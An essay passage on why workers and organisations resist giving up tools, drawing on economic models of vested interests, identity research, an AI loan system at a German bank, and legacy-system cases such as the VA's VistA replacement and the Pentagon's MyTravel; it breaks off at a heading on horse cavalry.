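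Nobody ordered these workers to stop using a tool, so the figures are only a rough guide to the losses a withdrawal would cause. They suggest that the losses would fall on people who are senior and well paid because they mastered the old way of working. These people also tend to have the most say in whether the change happens.

### How career stakes turn into organised opposition

In *Choosing Not To Grow*, Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992) modelled what happens when workers skilled in an old technology can vote on whether a new one is adopted. Workers live for three periods, and those who spend the first two using one technology can spend the third managing others who use it. Managers earn more when more young people work for them. A new technology would draw the young away, so experienced workers vote for a tax that makes adopting it impossible. The young vote against the tax, and so do older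 workers who never specialised. The economy either keeps adopting new technologies or stagnates, depending on how many people have a stake in the old one at the start.

The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), describes a long cycle in which each successful technology creates a group with reason to block the next, and innovation resumes only as that group leaves the economy. The 1992 version gives the real example of typesetters skilled in the old methods, who delayed computerised typesetting in many industrialised countries. In both versions, everyone understands their own interests perfectly.

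These voters know whether they will lose. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can reject a change that would benefit a majority, simply because some people don't know how it will affect them. Suppose 100 workers vote on replacing a tool. Forty are sure to gain 1 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 1 and forty will lose 1, but nobody knows who. Each of the sixty therefore expects

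(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −⅓.

All sixty vote no and the change fails by 60 to 40, although 60 people would have gained and the group would have been better off by 20. This can happen even if nobody has sunk costs, dislikes risk or acts irrationally.

If management imposes the change anyway, 60 of the 100 will find that they like it. Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms and later defended them. When voters reject a change, nobody learns who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. A trial that lets each worker learn whether she would gain could change the outcome of the vote.

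Compensation could also break it. If each of the 60 winners gave up two-thirds of her gain, the 40 raised would cover every loser's loss. But once people know whether they have won or lost, the winners have a majority and can vote to stop paying. Workers who expect this will want the money up front, or a contract.

Ciccone, in a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform*, showed that uncertainty doesn't always prevent change. If none of the 100 workers knew how they would fare, each would expect to gain 0.2 and all would vote for the change. It fails in the original example because 40 workers already know they will win, which leaves the other 60 with worse odds.

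He also pointed out that switching costs become sunk once people have incurred them. Suppose a worker needs 40 hours to learn a new tool that will save her only 30 hours over its lifetime, so she votes against it. If her employer makes her learn it anyway, she will then oppose going back, because she can't recover the 40 hours and would lose the 30 hours of savings. People who resisted a change can therefore end up defending it for good reasons, even if they still think it wasn't worth making.

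Although most employers don't hold votes about software, Fernandez and Rodrik's argument applies wherever the number of people against a change matters more than how much each would lose. A manager who needs 100 people to cooperate is in roughly that position. A union, however, may fight hardest for the few members who would lose most.

### How specific are AI skills?

Skill with AI is partly general. Someone who can describe a task precisely, check an answer and recognise a plausible mistake can use those abilities with any model. Knowledge of one model's weaknesses is much more specific to that model, and so are the agents that Pentagon developers built around Claude. There is little direct evidence on how much skill carries over between models, but an employer could measure it. Suppose people new to a model complete 10 tasks a day with it, experienced users complete 16, and people who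 switch from a rival model complete 14. Experience with the model adds six tasks a day, and the switchers already have four of those six, so two-thirds of the gain carried over.

Evidence on pay is easier to find but harder to interpret. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) found that better-paid programming jobs were concentrated in specialised or in-demand fields such as AI and machine learning. People who work in AI and machine learning mostly build AI systems, so they would keep their skills if an employer withdrew a chatbot. A high average wage also doesn't show what a worker would lose without the skill, since programmers who were already well paid may be the ones who learn AI. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) estimates the value of individual software skills from survey data on wages, but warns against reading its figures as people's actual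 pay.

A skill's value also depends on what else the worker knows, as *What is the Price of a Skill?* (2022) found for online freelancers. The same seems true of AI skills. *Reskilling the Workforce for AI* (Tambe, 2025) found that firms get more value from AI and algorithms when experts in the relevant field can use them, rather than only IT specialists. An accountant who is good with AI probably owes much of her advantage to knowing accounting, and she would keep that knowledge if she switched to another model.

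Most users should lose little skill when one model is replaced with a similar one, except those who have built a lot around one vendor's product. But if an employer withdraws AI altogether, even general skill with AI becomes useless there, and some people may have lost the ability to work without AI.

Some workers might welcome the withdrawal of AI tools. UX Tigers, a website about design careers, describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 2.26 million contracts from the freelance site Upwork. They found that credentials and reputation have counted for less in hiring since ChatGPT arrived. Established freelancers might regain some of their advantage if clients and competitors lost access to AI.

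Other freelancers would lose a line of work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that after ChatGPT's release the supply of freelancers shrank much less in fields that involve programming than in others, and attributed this to people moving into programming from other fields. Programming used to require long training. If these newcomers can program only with AI's help, they would lose more from its withdrawal than experienced programmers would, even though they may have spent far less time learning to use it.

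## How does a tool become part of a worker's identity?

A newcomer who can program only with AI's help might lose income if her employer took the AI away, and she might also stop thinking of herself as a programmer. *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000) added this second kind of loss to the standard economic model of choice.

In the standard model, a person's utility (how well off she is by her own standards) depends on what she does and what other people do. Akerlof and Kranton add her identity:

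utility = U(own actions, others' actions, identity)

Identity has its own equation:

identity = I(own actions, others' actions; categories, characteristics, prescriptions)

Categories are the social groups to which a worker assigns herself and others, such as "programmer" or "manager", and some have more status than others. Prescriptions are ideas about how people in a category should behave and what they should be like, which may or may not match her own characteristics. She gains utility when people follow the prescriptions and loses it when they don't, whether or not she is aware of this. In this model, people follow prescriptions mostly to preserve their idea of themselves, not to avoid punishment.

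Removing a tool can therefore make a worker worse off even if her pay and output stay the same. Suppose the office expert in tool A keeps her extra $3,000 a year after the switch to tool B, and soon produces as much as before. She valued being the person everyone asked about A at another $2,000 a year, but values being one of ten competent users of B at $500. She is $1,500 a year worse off, but a manager who looks only at pay and output will see no loss.

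Other people's actions can cause a loss too. Akerlof and Kranton cite Padavic, a researcher who worked among coal handlers at a power plant. Her male co-workers tossed her back and forth and tried to push her onto the conveyor belt, supposedly as a joke. She thought that having a woman do the same job had weakened their sense of themselves as men, and that they were defending it. Specialists may feel something similar when a tool lets outsiders do their work.

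Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people random labels, such as "odd" or "even". People were more likely to reward those who shared their label, even when the choice was anonymous and didn't affect their own payoff. This shows that arbitrary groups can change behaviour, but not that people will resist losing a tool. Akerlof and Kranton also acknowledge that such experiments don't prove that a "self" lies behind the behaviour.

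Third parties such as advertisers can also change how people think members of their social category should behave. An employer that has spent two years telling its engineers that good engineers use AI may have changed their idea of how an engineer should work. If it then withdraws the AI, it is asking them to work in a way it taught them to look down on.

### Identifying with a technology

A tool may matter to a worker's identity because it lets her do the work that defines her occupation, or because she has come to see the tool itself as part of her. Information systems researchers call the second case "IT identity". Michelle Carter and Varun Grover, who introduced the concept in *Me, My Self, and I(T)* (2015), define it as the extent to which a person sees using a technology as integral to their sense of self.

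The idea came partly from an exercise in 2010, when Carter and her colleagues asked students to go without their mobile phones for 24 hours and describe their reactions. Carter says in the University of Washington's *Information School's Michelle Carter explores our IT identities* that many young adults identified with their phones, as shown by how connected they felt to them, how much emotional energy they got from them and how much they depended on them for their well-being.

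Researchers now measure those three components with questionnaires. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Godinho, Oliveira and Neves (2026) surveyed 312 ChatGPT users in January and February 2025. Respondents thought about themselves with the tool and rated statements such as "I am connected with ChatGPT", "I feel energized" and "I am dependent on ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.5 for connection, 3.7 for energy and 3.7 for dependence, all slightly below the midpoint of 4. Respondents typically found ChatGPT useful, giving it an average of 5.2 for improving their work, but did not identify with it much.

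In a survey about ChatGPT, people who identified with it more were slightly less likely to oppose using it. The respondents were 26 on average, nearly half were students, and the survey didn't cover whether they used ChatGPT at work. It also didn't cover how they would react to losing it, so it provides little evidence about resistance to withdrawal.

### How people respond to an identity threat

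*Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011) says that one way an event can threaten an identity is by leaving a person unable to express it. Withdrawing a tool can do this directly, because a person may no longer be able to do what made her a member of the group. It can also reduce an identity's value, for example if colleagues start to regard expertise in the old system as outdated. Since the threat depends on how people interpret the event, the same announcement may alarm one user and leave another indifferent.

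Petriglieri's theory covers how people respond to such threats and the consequences for them and their organisations. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* tested it by collecting stories from 224 people and analysing 84 of them closely. The stories gave the theory some initial support, but also included three responses it had not covered: doing something constructive, ignoring the threat and asking for help. People reacted to past harm much as they did to harm they feared. If that holds for tools, a manager can't assume that objections will end once the tool is gone.

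Broadly, people can defend the identity they have or change it. Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do-All Over Again*, found that US librarians did both when internet search engines arrived. More than 70 search engines appeared between 1989 and 2011. Nelson and Irwin studied 199 articles about the internet from 22 years of journals written by and for librarians.

The University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013) describes four stages in librarians' response to internet search. They first dismissed it as a niche technology that would not spread, then accepted it for simple questions but reserved the harder ones for themselves. In the third stage, they tried to take charge of the technology by offering their expertise to search companies, but the companies pursued their own approach. *Learning to Love the Internet*, from the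 university's business school, describes this stage slightly differently, saying that librarians became teachers and promoters of search tools and that some worked with firms. In the last stage, librarians helped develop scholarly search engines and tools tied to library collections.

By then, librarians had changed their idea of the job from knowing the best answer to connecting people with useful material and helping them interpret it. Nelson and Irwin call the early stages a "paradox of expertise", because many librarians had already built searchable databases of their own collections and still misjudged what internet search could do. Their skill should have helped them foresee its potential, but their idea of a librarian's role seems to have got in the way.

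Librarians who resisted search engines in the early 1990s might have resisted losing them 20 years later, and they could have been right about their own interests both times. However, journal articles may not reflect what most librarians thought, and people who left the profession probably wrote few of them. Some occupations disappear before workers redefine them. The University of Oregon mentions elevator operators and street-lamp lighters as examples.

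### Loan consultants whose job an AI system took over

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from a large German banking group, which Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) call Main Finance in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* Its loan consultants used to decide for themselves who could borrow and on what terms. In 2017, the bank adopted a version of an AI system, CleverLoan, that made these decisions for private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants then typed in the customer's details and passed on the system's decision, which they could neither change nor fully explain.

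In 2019, Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the CleverLoan system. The consultants fell into two groups, though all had the same job description and tasks. Those who had done the job before CleverLoan mostly felt threatened by it. They had thought of themselves as problem solvers, and one compared the role to being a mayor or a pastor. Another said, "Now I feel more like a data entry assistant."

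Akerlof and Kranton's model fits these veterans well. They could no longer make the decisions that had defined the job of loan consultant, and people with little training now held the same title. One also thought the board had come to value other specialists more.

Some veterans defended their old role by cheating. CleverLoan rejected applicants who had lived in Germany for too short a time, so a consultant might change one year to two to get the loan approved. One suggested that their own motive was partly, perhaps subconsciously, to recover a lost capability. Others adapted, using CleverLoan's alerts to approach customers who might soon need money, or spending the time it saved on selling savings plans. Veterans also insisted that they were better than the newcomers. One said that veterans would know how to deal with a customer if the system went offline, while newcomers would have a big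 problem.

Many of the newcomers had come from the reception or the service desk, and they could work as consultants only because CleverLoan made the decisions. They liked it because it reduced their mistakes, gave them something to show the customer and spared them arguments about rejected loans. If the bank withdrew it, the newcomers might lose their consultant jobs, while the veterans might regain the part of the work they valued most. A survey that averaged the answers of all loan consultants could easily miss both reactions.

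Yet Strich and colleagues judged that both groups' identification with the software, or "IT identity", was weak, if it existed at all, because the consultants depended on CleverLoan but had no emotional attachment to it and couldn't influence it. The newcomers' occupational identity therefore depended on a tool they didn't see as part of themselves. Asking people whether they feel "connected" to an AI tool would miss this kind of dependence.

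### Programmers, clinicians and managers

Most research on AI and occupational identity, like the bank study, examines what people lose when AI arrives. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports "craft identity disruption" among the software practitioners interviewed. AI had taken over the creative part of programming, and some who now mostly evaluated its code wondered whether this was still the work they had spent years learning to do. Withdrawing the AI might restore their sense of craft, though they could still miss its speed.

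A tester in the same research thought instead that AI should be used to improve the quality of tests. The researchers understood her to be presenting testers as a human check that matters more as developers delegate more work. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) describes a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, in which a major drawback of testing was the feeling of being a "second-class citizen". If developers spend their days checking code that AI wrote, they will be doing something close to the work they used to look down on. Testers may then gain standing, which would give them a reason to regret the AI's removal.

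Melegati also notes that there is little research. Schmitt and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers at one large company about how AI had affected their identities. Junior engineers worried about ownership and agency, while senior engineers worried about responsibility for the code and control over it. In an earlier experiment by Melegati and colleagues, students described what a software developer is, and one of the four themes in their answers was the developer as a user of tools. That comes close to defining the occupation by its tools, but the participants were students who had no tool to lose.

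Researchers may have missed the chance to measure programmers' identities before AI. Melegati plans to reconstruct those identities from older studies, because developers who haven't adopted AI could now be hard to find.

*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) comes closer to studying withdrawal by asking software engineers to imagine arriving at work without their usual AI tools. It also asks about dependence, such as how often they use AI to reduce uncertainty, and overreliance, such as whether they would deploy AI-written code without human review. An engineer could score high on both and still define herself entirely by the products she ships rather than by her tools. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of people who went without language models, found that some participants saw using them as part of a basic capacity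 to work, which is closer to a belief about what a competent worker should do.

Evidence on clinicians is thinner. Mayer, one of the researchers who studied the bank, says in LMU's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* that AI is fundamentally changing professional identities in radiology and recruiting too. We can't tell from this whether radiologists have begun to define themselves through their AI tools or would object to losing them.

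Managers can feel threatened as well, and they often decide whether a tool stays. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, which presents work by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang for the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes technologies that improve an organisation's performance but weaken the role of the manager who must approve them. A manager may go from deciding to monitoring, lose decisions to an algorithm or a central analytics team, or have influence over fewer people and a smaller budget. For example, a procurement manager might delay a tool that clearly cuts costs because it would centralise decisions she now makes.

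Narayandas and Zhang recommend redefining the manager's role around harder judgments, giving her the right to override the system, and committing to a future role for her. They argue that these measures work only together, because a manager who can override an AI but no longer does the core work may still feel useless. The institute's account includes no data to test this claim. Some of what they call identity threat is also self-interest, since a manager who loses budget and staff may also lose pay and promotion.

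If they are right, managers will also differ over withdrawals, and those whose own position changed with AI will not be neutral judges of whether the tool works. A manager whose authority shrank when AI arrived may be quick to find reasons to remove it, while one who now runs a large operation with AI and few staff may be slow to do so.

### Is "identity" another name for something simpler?

A sceptic might say that the veteran loan consultants lost a valuable skill and the respect that came with it, and that calling this an identity threat adds nothing. The concept of identity also makes it easy to explain any outcome afterwards, by saying that a tool was part of people's identity if they kept it and wasn't if they gave it up. Akerlof and Kranton's model makes a prediction only if someone specifies in advance which categories and prescriptions matter.

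Usefulness is the easiest rival explanation to check. In Godinho and colleagues' survey, each component of IT identity had a correlation of about 0.5 with how much people thought ChatGPT improved their work. Usefulness and each component therefore share about a quarter of their variation (0.5² = 0.25), which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained. When the analysis of the 164 frequent users included usefulness, enjoyment and other experiences together, enjoyment predicted identity but usefulness hardly did. In earlier surveys on two other technologies, Carter, Petter and colleagues (*IT Identity*, 2020) found that IT identity still predicted how people used a technology after they included other predictors.

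These results suggest that IT identity is not just usefulness. But questionnaires measure usefulness imperfectly, so a question about identity may pick up some of the usefulness that other questions miss. A person might also say "I am dependent on ChatGPT" simply because it is very useful to her.

Skill and status are harder to separate from identity. *The IT Identity Threat* (Craig, Thatcher and Grover, 2019) develops a measure of threat that combines personal, social and task-related reasons for resisting a technology. The measure may help a manager predict who will resist, but the manager can't tell from a high score which reason is responsible. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, a person's identity includes the status of her category, so status and identity can't be entirely separate explanations in that model.

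Still, each explanation implies a different remedy:

| Source of the objection | What should make it fade |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | A substitute that does the work equally well |
| Skill | A substitute on which the worker's existing skill is worth as much |
| Career stake | A believable guarantee of pay and rank |
| Status | A new role that colleagues respect as much |
| Occupational identity | A tool or role that she accepts as proper to her occupation |

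Identity is worth treating as a separate explanation if some people still object after an employer has provided the first four remedies. If identity is the reason, their objections should be strongest where a tool marks membership of a group, as a horse did for cavalrymen or an aircraft does for pilots. But such tools often take years to master, so a comparison between occupations would not separate the effect of membership from the effect of skill.

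None of these studies gave people an equally good substitute and guaranteed pay, then counted who still objected. The closest case is the veterans at Main Finance, who kept their job title and still felt diminished, but they had also lost real authority. The best reason to take identity seriously is indirect. People favour those who share a randomly assigned label even when they gain nothing by it, so a label that took ten years to earn probably has some effect too.

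An employer could adapt the random-label experiments to tools. It would give all new staff the same software and training, but randomly assign half to a team named after the software, with its own meetings and mugs. Six months later, it would replace the software with an identical program under another name. Both groups would have the same skill, pay and usefulness at stake. If the named team objected more, group membership would be the likely reason. To separate identity from status, the employer could give both groups equal recognition and let people choose privately whether to keep the old version.

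How objections end could also help show whether identity is behind them. If it is, they should weaken once respected colleagues start using the new tool, even if the tool hasn't improved. Objections about usefulness could weaken too, if people take their colleagues' choice as a sign that the tool works, so the test would be clearest among people who had already tried the new tool and agreed that it was as good as the old one.

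## Why do old computer systems outlive the decision to retire them?

Staff rarely agree that the replacement for an old computer system is just as good. They may hold on to the old one because they are attached to it, or because they have noticed that the new one is worse. Either way, keeping legacy systems (old systems still in use after their owner has reason to replace them) is expensive. *Intensifying to cease* (Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad, 2019) cites a survey of US federal agencies in which maintaining such systems took 70% of a $62 billion annual IT budget.

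### What makes managers want to replace a system

Furneaux and Wade (2011), in *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, interviewed people who decide when to replace systems, then surveyed senior information systems managers in the United States and Canada. Managers were more inclined to replace a system if it couldn't do what they needed, if support for it was hard to get, or if it had few technical links to other systems. Heavy past investment in a system made no significant difference in the survey, although theory and the interviews had both suggested it would make managers less willing to replace it.

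*Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (2017) reports a second survey, of 112 senior managers, in which past investment did matter indirectly. The more an organisation had invested in a system, the riskier its managers thought replacing it would be, and the less they intended to replace it. Managers also thought complex systems were riskier to replace.

These two results are compatible, because an indirect effect can be too small for a survey to detect as a total effect. In an invented example, if each extra unit of investment raises perceived risk by 0.4 units, and each unit of risk lowers the intention to replace by 0.4, then each extra unit of investment lowers that intention by only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

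On a simple sunk-cost story, managers keep a system because they can't bear to waste what they spent on it. Furneaux and Wade's results fit better with the idea that the spending bought things that are hard to move. For example, an organisation may have paid to link its system to many other programs. If each link has an independent 2% chance of failing during a switch, the chance that at least one fails is

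1 − 0.98ⁿ for n links.

The risk is 33% with 20 links and 98% with 200. A manager who inherited the 200 links without paying for them would face the same risk, so it is a switching cost rather than a sunk cost.

However, managers may also exaggerate the risk of replacing an old system to justify what they spent on it, much as Arkes and Blumer's students rated the plane's prospects more highly once they had invested in it. A survey of managers' judgments can't rule this out. An organisation could check by asking engineers who had no part in the old system to estimate the risk.

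### How habits hold people back or help them across

Staff can delay a system's retirement even after managers have decided on it, partly because of habit. Recker (2016), in *Reasoning about Discontinuance of Information System Use*, describes Polites and Karahanna's (2012) account, in which users weigh the advantages of a new system against the costs of switching, which come partly from their habits and commitments. This can lead to inertia, where people keep using the old system even when a better one is available.

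Someone who has entered orders on the same screen for ten years no longer thinks about where the buttons are. On a new screen she has to look for every one, and she may work slowly for weeks. That slowdown is a real switching cost. Habit can also lead her to open the old program each morning before she has thought about which one to use. These effects of habit can look like the sunk cost effect, but they differ from it because neither depends on her remembering how long she took to learn the old screen.

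Recker adds that wanting to stop using a system is not simply the opposite of wanting to continue. People may keep a system they find barely useful if they would otherwise have to do the task without one. He found some initial support for this distinction at a large retailer that was considering whether to drop its software for planning promotions. Complaints about a tool are therefore poor evidence that staff would welcome its withdrawal without a replacement.

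Old habits can make users more or less willing to leave a system. *Breaking or keeping the habits* (2022) compares a large mortgage firm with an international telecommunications company and finds that some habits kept users attached to the old system. Others gave them a familiar way to start using the new one, as might happen if both systems began an order with the customer's number. Some habits also put users off the old system, because they resented them while still relying on them. For example, a clerk who has typed the same address into three screens for years may do it automatically but be glad to stop.

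An organisation that wants people to switch therefore has some reason to keep the familiar steps that work and get rid of the ones people hate. To tell them apart, it has to ask users.

### Why some firms improved a system in order to end it

Mehrizi and colleagues studied software companies that had to replace products built for MS-DOS, an early operating system, with products for Windows. One chief executive complained of having to "fight with the monster we have created over the years." The histories of three of the companies, which the researchers gave false names, show how much the size of the task varied:

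| Company | Clients using the old products | Recognised the need to change | Began winding the old products down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCo | About 10 | 1993 | 1994 |
| MedCo | About 50 | 1995 | 2001 |
| LargStrict | More than 200 | 1993 | 2002 |

At SmallCo, the financial officer was the main obstacle. Persuading him took more than a year because the MS-DOS product worked and clients were still asking for it. He and the chief executive then divided the business. The financial officer took the licence and the maintenance contracts, and a developer and two support staff left with him. SmallCo built its Windows product from scratch.

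MedCo had the opposite problem with some of its staff. Its newer developers became so critical of MS-DOS that they wanted to abandon it years before the Windows product was ready, while clients still needed support and the company still needed the income. For three years, managers defended the old product and kept improving it. When clients bought laser printers that MS-DOS could not operate, the developers had to learn more about MS-DOS than they ever had before. During one sales demonstration, a senior technician started listing the old product's limitations in front of a client, and the marketing manager trod on his toes to stop him.

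MedCo took more than three years to wind down its old product after the new one was ready in 2001. Employees with long experience of MS-DOS saw their expertise lose almost all its value, and the company helped them find jobs elsewhere.

LargStrict's products shared data with each other, so it could not replace them one at a time. Developing the new ones took seven years, three more than expected. The new products had to reproduce any change made to the old ones, so LargStrict refused many major client requests during the last two years of development. It then spent nearly another year building converters for the old data, which again meant learning more about MS-DOS.

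Mehrizi and colleagues conclude that organisations often have to strengthen parts of an old system for a time before they can end it. MedCo's developers kept improving a product that the company had already decided to end, because the work kept clients supplied until they could move. An outsider might mistake this for escalation of commitment. The difference is whether the spending makes the old system easier to leave. Converters make leaving easier, whereas a new feature that the replacement must copy makes it harder.

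Some organisations install a replacement system but never manage to retire the old one. *Stuck in the Middle* (Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila, 2025) describes this happening at an organisation that introduced a new system for analysing business data. Both systems were commercial products, and part of the difficulty was that the organisation did not control external systems. An organisation in this position has to maintain both systems, even if its staff have little attachment to the old one.

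### The long attempt to replace VistA

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides care to more than 9 million veterans and has relied on the VistA health record system for more than 30 years. VistA is costly to maintain and does not exchange records well with other organisations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public spending for Congress, reports in *Electronic Health Records* (2025) that the VA has tried to modernise VistA four times since 2001. The VA abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and capabilities that were never delivered.

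In 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decided to buy the commercial system that the US military was already installing, so that both could keep patient records in one place. In 2018, the VA signed a contract worth up to nearly $10 billion with the supplier, Cerner, which later became part of Oracle. In 2019, it estimated that the whole programme would cost $16.1 billion.

The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020. The VA paused in 2021 to fix problems, then added four more sites in 2022. In April 2023, it halted almost all further installations because clinicians and veterans said the system was not meeting expectations. The one exception, in March 2024, was a hospital in North Chicago that the VA runs jointly with the military.

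Staff at the first five sites remained unhappy with the system. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents disagreed that it enabled them to deliver high-quality care. By September 2024, this had fallen to 47%, but 75% still disagreed that the system made them as efficient as possible. GAO also interviewed 71 users in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 54 said the system had reduced their productivity and one said it had increased it. Users described seeing fewer patients, needing more staff and taking more steps to complete a task.

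These answers alone don't show that the system was bad, since people attached to VistA might have said the same. Most of the people GAO interviewed were department heads, who may have had more skill and standing to lose than junior staff.

But the system had faults regardless of what anyone thought of it. The VA's inspector general counted 360 outages, severe slowdowns and other failures at the first five sites, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The military's system had been overwriting patients' identity details in the VA's records. An update meant to keep pharmacists' records consistent with those of other clinicians failed its tests in February 2024. The VA had made more than 1,500 changes to the system's configuration by June 2024, and about 1,800 further requests were still waiting in February 2025.

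By September 2024, users had worked with the system for at least two years, which also suggests that unfamiliarity wasn't the main problem. If it had been, most should have found the work getting easier, but 34 of the 71 told GAO that their experience had neither improved nor worsened since April 2023. The fall from 78% to 47% could reflect practice, repairs or both, because the VA was fixing the system while people were learning it.

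The VA began installing the system again in 2026. In GAO's September testimony to a House committee, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris (2026) says the VA had committed $13.84 billion by early 2025 and aimed to complete about 170 sites by 2031. GAO's November testimony to the Senate, of the same title, reports that 13 sites switched within six months. VA OIG's *Inspection of the VA Battle Creek Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026) reports that leaders at Battle Creek, one of those sites, had felt prepared partly because they had already gone through the early stages before the 2023 halt.

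Nearly a decade after the VA decided to replace VistA with a commercial system, roughly nine in ten of its sites still use VistA. So far, 19 of about 170 have switched. The VA plans to switch 26 more in 2027. To finish by 2031, it would then have to switch about 31 a year for four years.

VA officials say that the four Michigan hospitals are generally meeting their performance targets, but the staff satisfaction survey is not complete, and the VA has not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. An association of VA doctors and dentists wants the department to stop for independent safety reviews and repairs (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). A former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings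 went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*).

The cost has risen as well. The VA originally estimated $16.1 billion over ten years. An independent estimate in 2022 put the cost at $49.8 billion, but that covered 28 years. The VA has since raised the limit on Oracle's contract by $17 billion, to $27 billion. Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that the VA's latest estimate for the programme is $56.5 billion, and that auditors are still waiting for the records they need to check it.

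If sunk costs influence the VA now, they probably favour the new system. Executives who have committed billions of dollars to replacing VistA would find it embarrassing to give up, so the sunk cost effect would push them to retire VistA sooner. The VA may also have good reasons to continue, since VistA's costs and limitations remain.

### The Pentagon's return to a travel system that people disliked

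Users had little attachment to the Defense Travel System (DTS), which makes it a cleaner test of whether attachment keeps old systems in use. The Pentagon introduced it in the 1990s for booking work trips and claiming expenses. Federal News Network describes it as widely disliked, and *Pentagon Quickly Abandons System Meant to Modernize Official Travel* (2023) quotes one user who called it "one of the worst programs I've dealt with in the Army." GAO estimated that the system was responsible for $965 million in improper payments between 2016 and 2018, though not all of that money was necessarily lost.

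Officials began looking for a replacement in 2015 and tested commercial software from November 2015 to October 2017. In 2018, the Pentagon ordered a prototype. It later awarded a separate contract, worth up to $374 million according to GAO, to develop the new system, MyTravel. Snyder reports in *Pentagon Pulls Plug on Replacement for Defense Travel System After 8 Months* that installing it cost $13 million.

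In October 2022, the Pentagon ordered organisations that already had MyTravel to use it for every function it supported. The order left out the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose staff did most of the travelling, because their financial systems did not yet work with MyTravel. In May 2023, the Pentagon cancelled MyTravel and told everyone to go back to DTS.

The Pentagon's explanation for canceling MyTravel changed. A spokesperson first blamed lower-than-expected travel, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon Cancels $374M Travel Management System Due to Low Demand*, but the department gave no data to support this. In July, an official quoted in Government Executive's *Pentagon's termination of MyTravel program receives bipartisan criticism* (2023) said the armed services needed to add features to their financial systems before they could switch.

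GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (2026), based partly on the Pentagon's own review of what went wrong, identifies four causes: nobody had enough authority to push the change through, managers planned the project poorly, they did not keep up with what the services needed, and they involved important users too late.

The Army, for example, had no say in key features until MyTravel was already operating. MyTravel lacked some functions that DTS had, and for a time could not handle long temporary postings. Organisations that used it had to correct financial transactions by hand, which made it harder for the services to get a clean audit. The commercial product was hard to customise, and new features were slow to arrive. GAO says these gaps made the services less motivated to switch.

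The Pentagon also never set a firm date for shutting DTS down, and it kept changing DTS while both systems were running. A worker who expects the old system to survive gains little by learning a new one that does less. It therefore made sense for each organisation to wait, but the case for MyTravel weakened as more of them did. A firm date might have ended the waiting, but enforcing it before MyTravel could do the work would have left some travellers without a usable system.

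Sunk costs alone don't explain this case well either. The Pentagon had spent years and millions of dollars on MyTravel, yet it dropped the new system within eight months of ordering people to use it. It has since chosen to improve DTS under a six-year plan that starts in fiscal year 2027. In making that choice, it considered staff familiarity along with cost, ease of use and compatibility with existing payment systems. People can be familiar with a system they dislike, and retraining them would still cost money.

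### Were people attached to the old systems, or right about the new ones?

In both government cases, the evidence that people correctly judged the replacement to be worse is much stronger than the evidence that they were attached to the old system. At the VA's first five sites, attachment may have added to the complaints, but it cannot account for outages and patient safety faults. At the Pentagon, users disliked DTS, but the armed services had practical reasons to prefer it to its replacement. These judgments apply to the replacements as they were at the time, so a clinician who was right to reject the VA's new system in 2022 could be wrong about the repaired version in 2026.

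Attachment is easier to find in the companies, though it was seldom the only obstacle. Some people at the mortgage firm and the telecommunications company kept using old systems out of habit. MedCo's senior experts tended to think most of the old technology was still viable, and they had built their skills on it. But MedCo's clients were right that they still needed the old product, because the new one did not yet exist. SmallCo's financial officer seems to have been wrong about future demand rather than attached to MS-DOS.

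These cases can't yield a reliable percentage, because auditors investigate projects that go wrong and look for management failures more than for users' feelings. If staff object to a good replacement out of habit but accept it after three months, probably nobody will write a report about it. Attachment may therefore be more common than these cases suggest, but also easier to overcome. The US military finished installing its version of the same Oracle system in March 2024, so even a very large organisation can complete such a change, whether or not its staff like the result.

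The VA could learn more from its unfinished survey by comparing staff at the 13 sites that switched in 2026 with staff at the first five sites, at the same number of months after each switch. Both groups had used VistA for years, but the newer group received a system with many of the faults repaired. If attachment to VistA caused most of the early complaints, the newer group should be about as unhappy as the first was. If they are much happier, the repairs are the likelier explanation, although better training could also have helped.

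## What happens when armed forces give up a weapon their people were trained on?

Attachment to a tool should be easier to find in armed forces than in offices. Soldiers and pilots may train for years on one weapon and serve in a unit organized around it. When the force gives up that weapon, they can lose the use of a skill, a route to promotion and a group of colleagues at once.

Armed forces also cancel weapons before they reach the people meant to use them. Most pilots have not built skill or standing by flying a helicopter that exists only as a prototype. If skill and identity are major causes of resistance, we would expect users to fight hardest for weapons already in service. The main defenders of a programme that ends early would then be its contractors and the politicians whose constituents work for them.

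### Horse cavalry between the world wars

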